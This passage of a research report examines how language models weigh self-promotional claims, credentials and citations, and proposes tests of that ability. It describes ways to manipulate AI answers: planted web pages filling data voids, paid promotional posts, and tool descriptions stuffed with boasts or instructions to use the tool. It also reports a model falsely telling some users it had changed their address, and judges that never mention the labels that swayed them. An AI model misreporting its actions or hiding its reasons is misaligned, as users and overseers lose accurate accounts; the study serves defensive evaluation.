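The wording of the disclosures makes this result hard to interpret. In the retention scenario, the analyst added "Same model I built when I sourced them", which apparently means the analyst had brought the start-up to the investment firm. A reader could easily miss this conflict of interest. One of the public-health disclosures said that the analyst's model had "predicted the spring surge two weeks before state surveillance caught it". This is a self-published claim of forecasting skill, and a language model that took it at face value had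 good reason to trust the analyst more. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how language models treat a clearly stated motive. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with explicit bonuses, language models did trust a recommendation less when the speaker stood to gain from it.

### An earlier study found that models ignored such details

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) seem to contradict the findings on technical detail. They collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no", then answered the question. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it.

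Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit's effect with that of a neutral change, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting a paragraph in technical language made no difference or lowered its win rate. Making a paragraph more obviously relevant raised its win rate, even when the researchers only added a first sentence to state which question the text was about.

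The difference could be due to the models, since Wan and colleagues tested systems from 2023 such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. It could also be due to the tasks. The paragraphs in their study averaged 365 words and already contained plenty of evidence, so one more reference may have added little, while in the message threads the analyst's description of a method was often the only one. The measures also differed, and a yes-or-no answer can miss a shift in confidence that a numerical estimate would show. Nobody appears to have run the same models on both tasks, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

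The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Misapplied jargon did little to make the analyst more convincing, just as technical language did little for a web page. A method that suited the question did help the analyst, and this could be a more sophisticated form of the relevance that Wan and colleagues found so effective. In one exception, OLMo chose the analyst with misapplied jargon as the most credible source in 78% of trials, compared with 9% for a bare claim.

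Both studies also found that a model's assessment of a text in isolation poorly predicts how it will use that text. In Wan and colleagues' study, models' ratings of how convincing single paragraphs were correlated little with which paragraphs won. A chatbot may therefore give a sensible answer when a user asks whether a forecaster's accuracy claim is convincing, yet still give the claim too much weight when advising the user on which forecaster to hire.

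### Citations and credentials

Later studies suggest that signs of authority affect models inconsistently. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Adding a citation increased the average error rate across true and false claims in all seven models. An invented citation did the most damage on true claims, raising the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points.

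Invented citations reduced errors on false claims in three of the models (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini). The citations seem to have made these models more doubtful of both true and false claims. Three other models became somewhat more likely to accept false claims. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. Some of the doubt may have been reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, but it still led the models to wrong answers.

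Personal credentials had a clearer effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions followed by one line saying who thought which answer was correct, with no reason given. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell to 19% when a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer and rose to 92% when the physician endorsed the correct one. A first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only two points. Trusting a physician more than a student is sensible, but a forecaster can easily describe himself as an expert.

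Authority may depend on the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how credible people and models found vague, spiritual-sounding statements from a scientist and from a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible. In ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, but they rated him much lower when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the style suited the speaker, even though both sets of statements were equally empty. A forecasting company that reports Brier scores uses the vocabulary readers would expect of it.

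Models are also unlikely to mention these influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers. The models favored answers labeled "expert" over those labeled "human", and both over answers from a language model, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. If a model recommends a forecaster because of impressive credentials, asking for its reasons may not reveal this.

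Adding statistics to an argument doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-4o write arguments for false answers to questions, then rewrite them to include statistics. In 11 of 18 combinations of model and subject, the models resisted the statistical version better. But on medical questions, adding statistics reduced how often GPT-4o mini kept the right answer, from 43% to 28% of cases. Some of the invented statistics contradicted each other, which may have weakened the arguments. The researchers also chose questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, which means many of the models could probably answer them correctly too. Training data can't show how many customers an invented start-up keeps, and it usually won't show an obscure forecaster's real accuracy either.

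### A Brier score of 0.08

Suppose one forecaster writes "We are usually right" on their website and another writes "Brier score 0.08 over 412 questions". The message-thread results suggest that a model will find the second claim much more persuasive, whether or not anyone can check it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used forecasters' accuracy claims. Experiments with tool listings, where a seller can offer either praise or checkable specifications, are somewhat closer to this case.

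Some extra trust would be reasonable if the forecaster expects an audit, because the second claim is specific enough to refute. But even an accurate score of 0.08 would show no skill if 9% of the events happened, because always forecasting 9% would score about the same.

The impossible statistics in the threads were in one way an easier test than most forecasters' claims, because a careful reader could find the error in the message itself. A few accuracy claims have errors of this kind. For example, nobody can be right on exactly 93% of 20 yes-or-no questions, because 18 correct answers make 90% and 19 make 95%. But even a model that checked every number would find no contradiction in an invented Brier score of 0.08 over 412 questions. To discount that claim properly, the model has to notice that it lacks information such as the base rate, the list of forecasts and the scorer's name.

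## What happens when models read self-promotion in web pages and tool listings?

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating tech journalists on his website and put himself first. The page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's system repeated the page almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Claude did not repeat the ranking, though it may only have been slower to find it.

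In the experiments on motives and statistics, researchers chose what the models read. Germain tested products that search for their own sources, and many people would use such products to ask about a forecaster.

The answers soon changed. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page and later coverage of it. That was a good answer, but by then ChatGPT could read journalists' reports exposing the hoax, and most small forecasters will never attract that kind of coverage.

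Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with her own page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming him. Germain thinks the main reason was the extra coverage of his claim, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim while saying it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make a chatbot more likely to repeat it, because the debunking adds another page that contains the claim. Repeated tables similarly swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

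Germain found the same weakness on more serious subjects. Gizmodo reports that AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and that answers about gold retirement accounts came straight from press releases.

### When the boast is the only source

Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which the web has little or no reliable content. Hot-dog-eating journalists were an extreme case, because a chatbot that searched for them found Germain's page and no competing account. A search for an obscure forecaster's accuracy may likewise return only the forecaster's own website.

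The hot-dog claim was in one respect easier to doubt than a claim of forecasting skill. A real contest would have left other evidence, such as local news stories or posts by other contestants, so the lack of any was a reason for doubt. A genuine forecasting record often has no public evidence beyond the forecaster's own account, so a model can infer much less from finding nothing else.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a larger version of the test. They constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page turned up in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source, and in 42% when it was on an established site or the researchers had submitted it to search engines. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the content they cited or used. Asking in a skeptical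 tone helped only slightly. The page's absence from the other 69% of responses isn't good evidence of vigilance, since the model's search may simply not have found it.

Where an author publishes seems to matter a lot. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and posted about it on public platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. In a separate comparison, pages the researchers hosted themselves went uncited for a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's success may therefore have depended on having an established website, and a new forecasting start-up might do worse with its own site.

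The start-up could instead pay a vendor to promote it cheaply. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote another made-up topic. The vendor put 13 posts on five platforms, and one search service cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the tactic works. But such posts are harder to discount than a company's own page, because their web addresses don't identify who paid for them.

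### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain told Scientific American that "in something like 44 percent of cases" ChatGPT cites a company's blog post ranking that company first. The figure appears to come from *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), which classified the pages ChatGPT used as sources when answering 750 questions about the best software, products and marketing agencies. Blog posts listing the "best" of something made up 43.8% of those pages, but this count includes lists by magazines, reviewers and other outsiders as well as lists by companies that rank themselves first.

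In 34% of its answers about software, ChatGPT used a list from the website of a company it recommended. The share was 17.2% for agencies and 4% for products. Companies didn't always rank themselves first in these lists; one maker of rental-management software put itself seventh.

Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools and gains when companies worry about their visibility in AI answers. He concluded that software companies and agencies should publish such lists. The published breakdown shows what the 43.8% covers, but someone who heard only the later version could not have known.

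Other marketing firms have since made their own counts. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations on six platforms between December 2025 and February 2026. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* covers 18,084 questions about software.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allsopp | "Best" lists by anyone, among all of ChatGPT's sources | 43.8% |
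| Allsopp | Software answers using a recommended company's own list | 34% |
| Peec AI | Citations that went to lists whose publisher ranked itself first | About 11% |
| Minuttia and Convex Works | Self-promotional lists, among all the lists that answers cited | 34–47% |

These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show a trend. Peec AI also found large differences between products, with ChatGPT at 3.6% and Google's AI Mode at 10.3%. Peec AI saw no steady decline over the 12 weeks it studied, while Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% fall from one month to the next.

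### A citation is not a recommendation

An AI answer can cite a self-promotional page without endorsing its claims. The search consultant Lily Ray, who gave Germain the tip for his test, checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June (Ray, 2026, *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win in AI Search*). The answers cited companies' self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) Google did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

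For example, the help-desk company Pylon ranked itself first and praised Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. Google cited Pylon's page but recommended the other three. This is close to what a vigilant reader should do, since praise for a competitor works against the author's interests and is therefore more credible than self-praise.

Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but her data can't establish that. She has no comparable figures from before the supposed change, and the companies that Google recommended were mostly famous ones with many outside endorsements. Google may have ignored the little-known companies because they were little known, regardless of who wrote the lists. The 69% also doesn't show that the lists failed, because succeeding in the other 31% of cases would be a large gain for a company that otherwise had almost no chance of a recommendation.

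*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) reports an experiment in which Ahrefs published 34 pages promoting either its new conference or its established software, then tracked 9,886 answers from four AI assistants. The conference gained 72 mentions in places where it had not appeared before, and 82% of those were in answers that cited one of the new pages. For the software, the figure was only 6%, because the assistants already had plenty of other sources about it.

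An obscure forecaster is in a similar position to the conference, so self-promotion should help that forecaster more than it helps Kalshi. But the effect varied widely by assistant. In answers to one question, Microsoft's Copilot named the conference 65% of the time by May, while ChatGPT never did. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% didn't name the conference.

*Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a smaller benefit in a larger sample of 10,000 pages that AI answers cited. Answers mentioned a company 39% of the time when they cited its own list, compared with 19% otherwise, but its chance of a recommendation rose only from 4% to 7%. The list may not have caused all of that rise, because a search is more likely to find a company's page when the company suits the question.

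Favoring famous names protects users from some unknown boasters, but it isn't the same as evaluating their claims. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search engines ranked an unknown name lower even when they had a complete description of its product. A model that behaved this way with forecasters would discount a newcomer's excellent audited record and accept any claim Polymarket made about itself.

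Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Google updated its spam policies to mention attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses". PPC Land (2026) points out that this introduced no new rules, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google said it was clarifying rules it already enforced.

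Spam policies are difficult to enforce, partly because promotion can appear on a reputable site. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes research from Cornell Tech in which a single planted comment could change what an AI recommended. A spam policy also does little to stop forecasters from publishing accurate but flattering numbers, such as Finley's 96.6%, which would not have broken it.

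### Praise in tool listings

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, often choose that software from public directories, where each provider writes the description of its own tool. If forecasting companies listed their services in such a directory, an agent that needed a forecast would choose among them using descriptions the companies had written themselves.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether models use it. They gave models 258 requests, each with two copies of the same tool, one of which had a sentence added to its description, and showed each pair in both orders. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

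| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the most effective function for this purpose" | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The same claim, plus an instruction to use the tool whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 in both models. That figure overstates the effect of boasting, because the most effective edits told the model to use the tool, and a model may follow such an instruction without rating the tool more highly. The edit in the first row only boasts, and it still made the edited copy three to four times as popular. The number of users made little difference, although detailed statistics strongly swayed models in the message threads that Pradhan and Goley tested. A user count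 is much weaker evidence of whether a tool works than a sample size is of how reliable an estimate is.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang separated praise from information more carefully. For the main study, Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools that could do the same job. Some descriptions included praise with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" or a statement that well-known software architects vouched for the tool. Others included a specification, such as a forecast grid of 9 km.

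Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On three subjects Wang set aside for a final check, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A single superlative raised the share by 31 and 39 points, and a specification raised it no more than that. Two raters have yet to confirm that none of the praise contains a checkable claim, so these numbers could still change.

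The models may have had some reason to give the specification little weight, since nobody had checked it and a 9 km grid hardly matters to someone asking whether to take an umbrella. But "world-class" carries even less information, because any provider can write it. Wang explains that providers add praise because each gains by praising its own tool, whatever the others do. Once they all do it, their shares return to where they started. A vigilant agent should then treat the praise as uninformative, like a boast that skilled and unskilled forecasters make equally often.

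### Choosing a tool is not believing a claim

A model that picks the praised tool may not believe the praise. Wang required the models to choose one of two equally suitable tools, so following the praise never meant picking a worse one. List order had an even larger effect: when the two descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's, though the descriptions gave no reason to think it was better. By contrast, a user who asks whether a forecaster is skilled wants a probability, and a model can give a low one.

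Choices in which the praised tool couldn't do the job are more revealing. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither small model ever chose it. When the tool had a numerical limit that was too low for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Wang made this split after seeing the data, and mini's figure is based on only two subjects. In the comparison Wang had planned, which combined both kinds of limit, praise raised nano's wrong choices by 13 percentage points.

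The worst results came from a task with a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted files up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano chose the inadequate tool 50% of the time without praise and 80% of the time with praise. Praise seems to have done more harm when the numbers were harder to compare. If the same is true when models compare forecasters, it would be a serious weakness, because Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.15 are hard to compare when they come from different questions.

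Larger or newer models may do better. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them, though Claude Opus never did. The study tested whether models could spot a bad offer, not how they weigh praise, but it shows that generalizing from two small models is risky.

### Labels and structured listings

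An earlier, exploratory study by Wang tested two warnings on five models. Without a warning, all five preferred a sales-heavy description to a neutral description of the same tool. The sales-heavy description was also longer and hinted at extra abilities, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of praise. Labeling the promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share of choices by 26 to 34 points in four of the models but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A general warning in the instructions that some tools came from commercial partners changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, by 12 points. The reminder about incentives in the YouTube sponsorship experiment had a similarly weak effect.

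The label may work better because it identifies which tool to doubt. But both descriptions were of the same tool, so the models lost nothing by moving away from the labeled one. The experiment can't show whether a model would still choose a sponsored tool that was clearly better, so we can't tell whether the models were using good judgment or would distrust any sponsored tool.

Changing the format of tool listings is an alternative to asking the model to be suspicious. Wang put each tool's limits into separate fields and measured how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the limit was a number.

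| | Praise on the weaker tool | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in ordinary sentences | 49% | 84% |
| Limits in separate fields | 75% | 88% |

Wang assembled this comparison afterwards from two studies. It suggests that nano could compare the numbers fairly well except when praise interfered, and that removing the praise helped more than adding fields. Removing the praise also helped mini, but adding fields made no clear difference. Wang recommends that directories remove praise, add the fields, and randomize the order of their lists, though nobody has tested all three together.

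A directory of forecasters could have fields for the number of questions, the Brier score, the score from always stating the base rate, and who scored the forecasts. An empty field would make missing information easier for a model to notice than it would be in a paragraph of marketing. Wang points out that the fields help only if their contents are accurate, so the directory would also have to verify them. Otherwise a forecaster could enter an invented Brier score of 0.08, and a model might treat it as fact.

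On the open web, nobody can make forecasters fill in such fields, and Minuttia and Convex Works found that only 16% of self-promotional lists clearly disclosed the company's connection to the product. Search software could supply part of this disclosure by checking whether the company a page praises also owns the site. This check would flag Kalshi's page about Kalshi, but it would miss a founder's figure repeated by a blogger, or 13 posts that a vendor wrote for $14.

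## How could the ability be tested directly?

A short search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no evaluation of how language models treat forecasters' claims about their own accuracy, but may have missed one. Several experiments have tested parts of the ability, and a direct test could borrow most of its methods from them.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) came closest to a direct test, because it set a source's own accuracy figure against an independent audit. A seven-billion-parameter model first answered a question using clues that determined how confident it should be. A source then gave the opposite answer and stated how often it was right. The model should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so a source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80%. The model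 chose correctly 64% of the time at first, and 84% after Yang and Yeung trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

They then added an audit that contradicted the source's figure. Training reduced how often the model followed the audit from 46% to 25%. The model had learned to use the number in the source's own statement, and it kept doing so when the audit disagreed. Moving the audit closer to the decision raised the share to 56%, but the model's choices then hardly depended on anyone's accuracy. Teaching a model to use accuracy figures may therefore make it more easily fooled by forecasters who exaggerate their skill. However, the sources in this test weren't forecasters and had no stated reason to exaggerate.

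One study in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* did involve forecasts. It showed six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10. On a 100-point scale, all six models rated a new river forecast 16 to 41 points more likely to be true when the better forecaster made it. The study also varied how the better forecaster explained the success. Saying that the readings came from a marked post in the water didn't reliably help. On other questions about the village, it reduced the better forecaster's advantage in four of the six models, and crediting a river spirit reduced it further in all six. But these models could see the complete record, which readers of a forecaster's website usually can't.

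In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models only a summary of a source's record, saying that its "independently checked" forecasts were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. They then gave the models the source's probability that a coin would land heads. Qwen3-32B gave the less accurate source slightly less weight. For every ten-point change in the source's probability, the model's estimate changed by 9.9 points if the source was 95% accurate and 8.2 points if it was 55% accurate. Gemma 3 27B adopted both sources' probabilities in full. None of the accuracy figures was self-published, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have trusted them less if they had come from the source itself.

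### A proposed prompt test

The following test is a proposal that nobody has run. It would use invented forecasters, so that models couldn't draw on training data about them. Each prompt would describe one forecaster and one accuracy claim as part of an ordinary task, such as choosing a forecasting service for a shipping company. Researchers would start with a single description and change one feature at a time.

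| Feature | Versions | How a careful reader should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the figure | The forecaster, a rival, or a disinterested auditor | Trust the auditor more than the forecaster, and a rival's praise more than self-praise |
| What the publisher gains | Nothing, a subscription fee, or a fee refunded after a bad year | Trust the claim least when the fee doesn't depend on accuracy |
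| Whether readers can check the forecasts | No list, or a dated list of every forecast | Trust the claim more when there is a list |
| How precise the number is | "About 94%" or "94.1%" | Make no difference |

The number of forecasts must stay the same when the precision changes, because a figure based on 412 questions is better evidence than one based on 12. *Resist and Update* (2026), also by Yang and Yeung, uses this kind of matching. It presents the same disagreement in at least nine versions, some of which give the model a good reason to change its answer and some of which only pressure it.

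The model would read the description and estimate the probability that the forecaster is skilled, meaning that they would beat a simple base-rate rule on next year's questions. Researchers need the right answer to score that estimate. They can't know it for a real start-up, but they can simulate a population of forecasters with set levels of skill and publication habits. The right answer is then the share of skilled forecasters among those with the same published evidence.

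If 10% of the simulated forecasters are skilled and all the forecasters behave as in the earlier worked example, the correct probability that a forecaster is skilled is 18% given a self-published claim, 64% given an audited one, and 10% when everyone publishes the same claim.

| Response | Self-published | Audited | Everyone publishes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 18% | 64% | 10% | 0 points |
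| Credulity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 49 points |
| Blanket scepticism | 10% | 10% | 10% | 21 points |
| Discernment | 20% | 60% | 10% | 2 points |

The average error can make a sceptical model look better than it is. If one prompt in ten described an audit and the rest described self-published claims, a model that always answered 10% would be wrong by only 13 points on average. Researchers should also report how much higher the model's answers are for the audited forecaster than for the self-published one. The difference should be 46 points, but it would be zero for both the credulous model and the model that always answers 10%.

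Small changes to a prompt can change the right answer. If the audited forecaster also advertises, and the advertisement and the audit are independent evidence, the right answer rises from 64% to 78%. A version in which a rival praises the forecaster requires assumptions about how often rivals do this. If they publicly praise 20% of their skilled competitors and 2% of their unskilled ones, for example, the right answer is 53%.

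The test also has to inform the model about the publication habits. A prompt could state them outright, but a capable model could then answer by applying Bayes' rule, without being vigilant. A harder version would show the model a register of earlier forecasters, with what each one published and how an outsider later scored them. The model would have to notice for itself that many of the self-published claims failed. The most realistic version would provide only a company's website. No single number would be correct, but researchers could still check whether each change moved the model's answer in the right direction. Using all three versions would help locate a failure. A model might do well with stated rates and badly with websites, much as the models that Wu and colleagues tested did well in short scenarios and badly with real advertisements.

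### Does the model follow the forecaster?

A separate set of prompts could test whether a model that gives a sensible probability of skill also uses it when making a forecast. Suppose the invented forecaster gives a 70% chance of a port strike, and the best estimate from everyone else is 30%. Assume that a skilled forecaster's number is right, that an unskilled one's is worthless, and that both are equally likely to say 70%. If the forecaster has an 18% chance of being skilled, the model should move 18% of the way from 30% to 70% and answer 37%. It should answer 56% if the forecaster has passed the audit, and 34% if everyone publishes the same claim. A model that gives the self-published forecaster an 18% chance of being skilled but answers 62% has moved 80% of the way.

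*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) describes a model combining real forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. When the researchers asked for its reasoning, its response described giving more weight to experts whose recent predictions were more accurate. But a model's explanation may not match what it did, so a direct test should calculate the weights from its answers.

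*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar calculation in a game in which a model guesses which of two urns a chip came from. A reporter draws another chip and announces its color, truthfully 80% of the time, though the model isn't told this rate. The researchers can work out from the model's final probability how reliable it must have assumed the reporter to be. An inferred reliability of 50% means the model ignored the report.

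The study also separates sessions in which the model ignored the reporter from those in which it made an assessment. The same separation would matter for forecasters, because a model that answers 10% in eight of nine runs and 80% in the other averages 18%, the right answer for a self-published claim, without ever giving it. Researchers should therefore repeat each prompt many times and report the spread of answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* sampled between 200 and 500 answers for each version of a question.

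That study also provides a useful way to express the results, as the factor by which the model multiplies the odds. Raising the stated accuracy of its predictor from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4 in one small model and 1.5 in another. For forecasters, this factor is the likelihood ratio implied by the model's answers. A model that goes from 10% to 80% after reading an advertisement has multiplied the odds by 36, but the advertisement justifies a factor of only 2, and even an audit justifies only 16.

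### A proposed training test

Another proposed test would examine how a model treats claims it read in training, which the prompt test can't show. Researchers could write documents about 30 invented forecasters who all have the same claimed accuracy. The documents would attribute the figure to the forecaster's own website for ten of them, to an independent audit for another ten, and to nobody for the rest. The researchers would then fine-tune a model on these documents and ask it about each forecaster without showing it the documents.

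It would be better to train three copies of the model than one, because the researchers could then present each forecaster's figure as self-published to one copy, audited to another and unattributed to the third. A trustworthy-sounding name would then help all three versions equally. The documents should take many forms, as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Some should name the source before the figure and others after it, because word order affected what models learned in earlier studies.

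The number of documents required could be a practical problem. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents to plant a false fact. At 2,000 per forecaster, this test would require 60,000, though fewer might be enough because a claim about an invented forecaster doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned.

The researchers would ask the model how likely each forecaster is to be skilled and, in a separate conversation, who calculated the forecaster's accuracy figure. If the model can't name the source and rates all three groups as equally likely to be skilled, it has probably lost the attribution. If it correctly answers that the forecaster calculated the figure but gives it as much weight as an audited one, it has kept the attribution without using it. Better labelling of training text might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

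The right answer for an unattributed figure depends on where such figures usually come from. If nine in ten come from forecasters and one in ten from audits, it is 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 64%, or about 23%. The model's answer should therefore be only slightly higher when the source is removed than when the figure is attributed to the forecaster. A model that answers 60% is giving the figure almost as much credence as if it came from an audit.

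Documents like these would give the model little evidence that the source matters. In a second version, the documents could also include other forecasters and their later results, which would support audited claims more often than self-published ones. Researchers would then ask the model about new forecasters, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with new aliases. If the model distinguished the sources only in this version, it would be able to learn the difference but would need more evidence than most text about forecasters provides.

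### Separating discernment from caution

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recommend a forecaster, researchers could use signal detection, the method behind the d′ and c formulas of Basta and colleagues. Sensitivity (d′) would measure how well a model tells skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, with zero meaning that it accepts both groups equally often. Bias (c) would measure the model's overall tendency to reject forecasters, with a negative value meaning that it tends to accept them.

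In the simulation, a model that recommends everyone who advertises accepts 80% of skilled forecasters and 40% of unskilled ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.1 and a bias of −0.3. A model that recommends only those who pass an audit accepts 80% and 5%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.5 and a bias of 0.4. If everyone publishes the same claim and no other evidence exists, even a perfect reader has a sensitivity of zero. Researchers should therefore compare a model's sensitivity with the best that the evidence allows, not with a fixed pass mark.

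In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta and colleagues gave each of their seven models about 1,860 questions and kept those it answered the same way four times in a row. From these, they chose up to 150 questions the model had answered correctly and up to 150 it had answered incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to each question in the first set and the right answer to each question in the second.

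The user's messages contained no argument and differed in one clause, which might express plain disagreement, claim expertise ("I'm a board-certified specialist in this exact area") or cite a textbook the model couldn't look up. For each model, the table gives the share of false corrections it accepted, then the share of valid ones.

| Model | Plain disagreement | Claimed authority | Cited textbook |
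|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 5% / 56% | 14% / 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 7% / 61% | 14% / 67% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 75% / 90% | 78% / 86% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 66% / 88% | 81% / 91% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 62% / 88% | 74% / 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 82% / 92% | 97% / 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | 97% / 99% | 96% / 98% |

Claimed authority made GPT-6 Luna Pro accept more corrections, both valid and false. Its bias fell from 1.08 to 0.73 while its sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.63 to 1.72, so it became easier to persuade but no worse at telling when the user was right. When the user cited a textbook, DeepSeek accepted false corrections about as readily as valid ones, so it had almost no sensitivity left. Someone who looked only at valid corrections would have rated DeepSeek far above GPT-6 Luna Pro.

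If anything, the citations should have made the task easier for a model that could recognize real textbooks, because the user cited real ones when right and invented ones when wrong. Stronger wording didn't help the user much either. Both GPT-6 models yielded to the user less often as the messages became more forceful, so a forecaster who makes grander claims might persuade a strong model less.

The experiment has a weakness because its valid and false corrections concerned different questions. Models may have accepted corrections more readily on the questions they got wrong because those were harder. The proposed prompt test would avoid this problem by describing skilled and unskilled forecasters the same way and changing only the evidence.

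Signal detection can't replace the probability scores, because a model can rank forecasters correctly while trusting all of them too much. A model that answered 60% for self-published claims and 95% for audited ones would separate the two well, but it would still be far too confident in both.

### What could make the results misleading?

Each conversation should contain only one version of the prompt, because a model that sees them all can easily spot what changed. The subscription fee should appear among ordinary details, such as the company's location and opening hours, because putting it right next to the accuracy claim would strongly hint that the claim is suspect. Some prompts should describe a surprising claim with excellent evidence, so that a model can't succeed by doubting everything. Researchers could also run a version that points out the company's financial motive, to measure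 how much the hint helps.

The wording of the question also matters. In the coin experiment, Li and colleagues asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, which should give equivalent answers. After seeing sixteen new tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept the source's number when asked for the expected number of heads, but revised it when asked for the probability. A test of forecasting claims should therefore ask for both the probability that one forecaster is skilled and the number of skilled forecasters in a group of 100 like them. Asking models how confident they are may reveal little, since the models in Basta and colleagues' study mostly reported confidence between 83 and 99, even for wrong answers.

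A model may express doubt about a forecaster and then hire them anyway, or the reverse. Basta and colleagues ran a second experiment in which models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only for a verified user. Llama 3.3 70B had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure, but it never changed an address without verification, and neither did four other models. The task was easier in one way, because the instructions stated the rule and a system message reported whether the user had passed. Still, the result shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. A test of forecasting claims could give an agent a budget and let it buy forecasts from an audited company or a self-published one at the same price. Researchers should check what the agent bought rather than rely on its report, since Ministral 3 8B told 20% of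 verified users that it had changed their address when it had not.

If a model grades the answers, it may be influenced by precise statistics as much as the models being tested. Numerical answers and recorded purchases don't need a grader, but written advice does. Basta and colleagues used a grader from a model family they weren't testing, and had three people independently classify a sample of the replies the grader had classified. They agreed closely on whether a model had given way, but much less on how it explained the change. A grader from another company could still share the weakness, so researchers should remove the accuracy claim from the text before grading and ask only which forecaster the model recommends.

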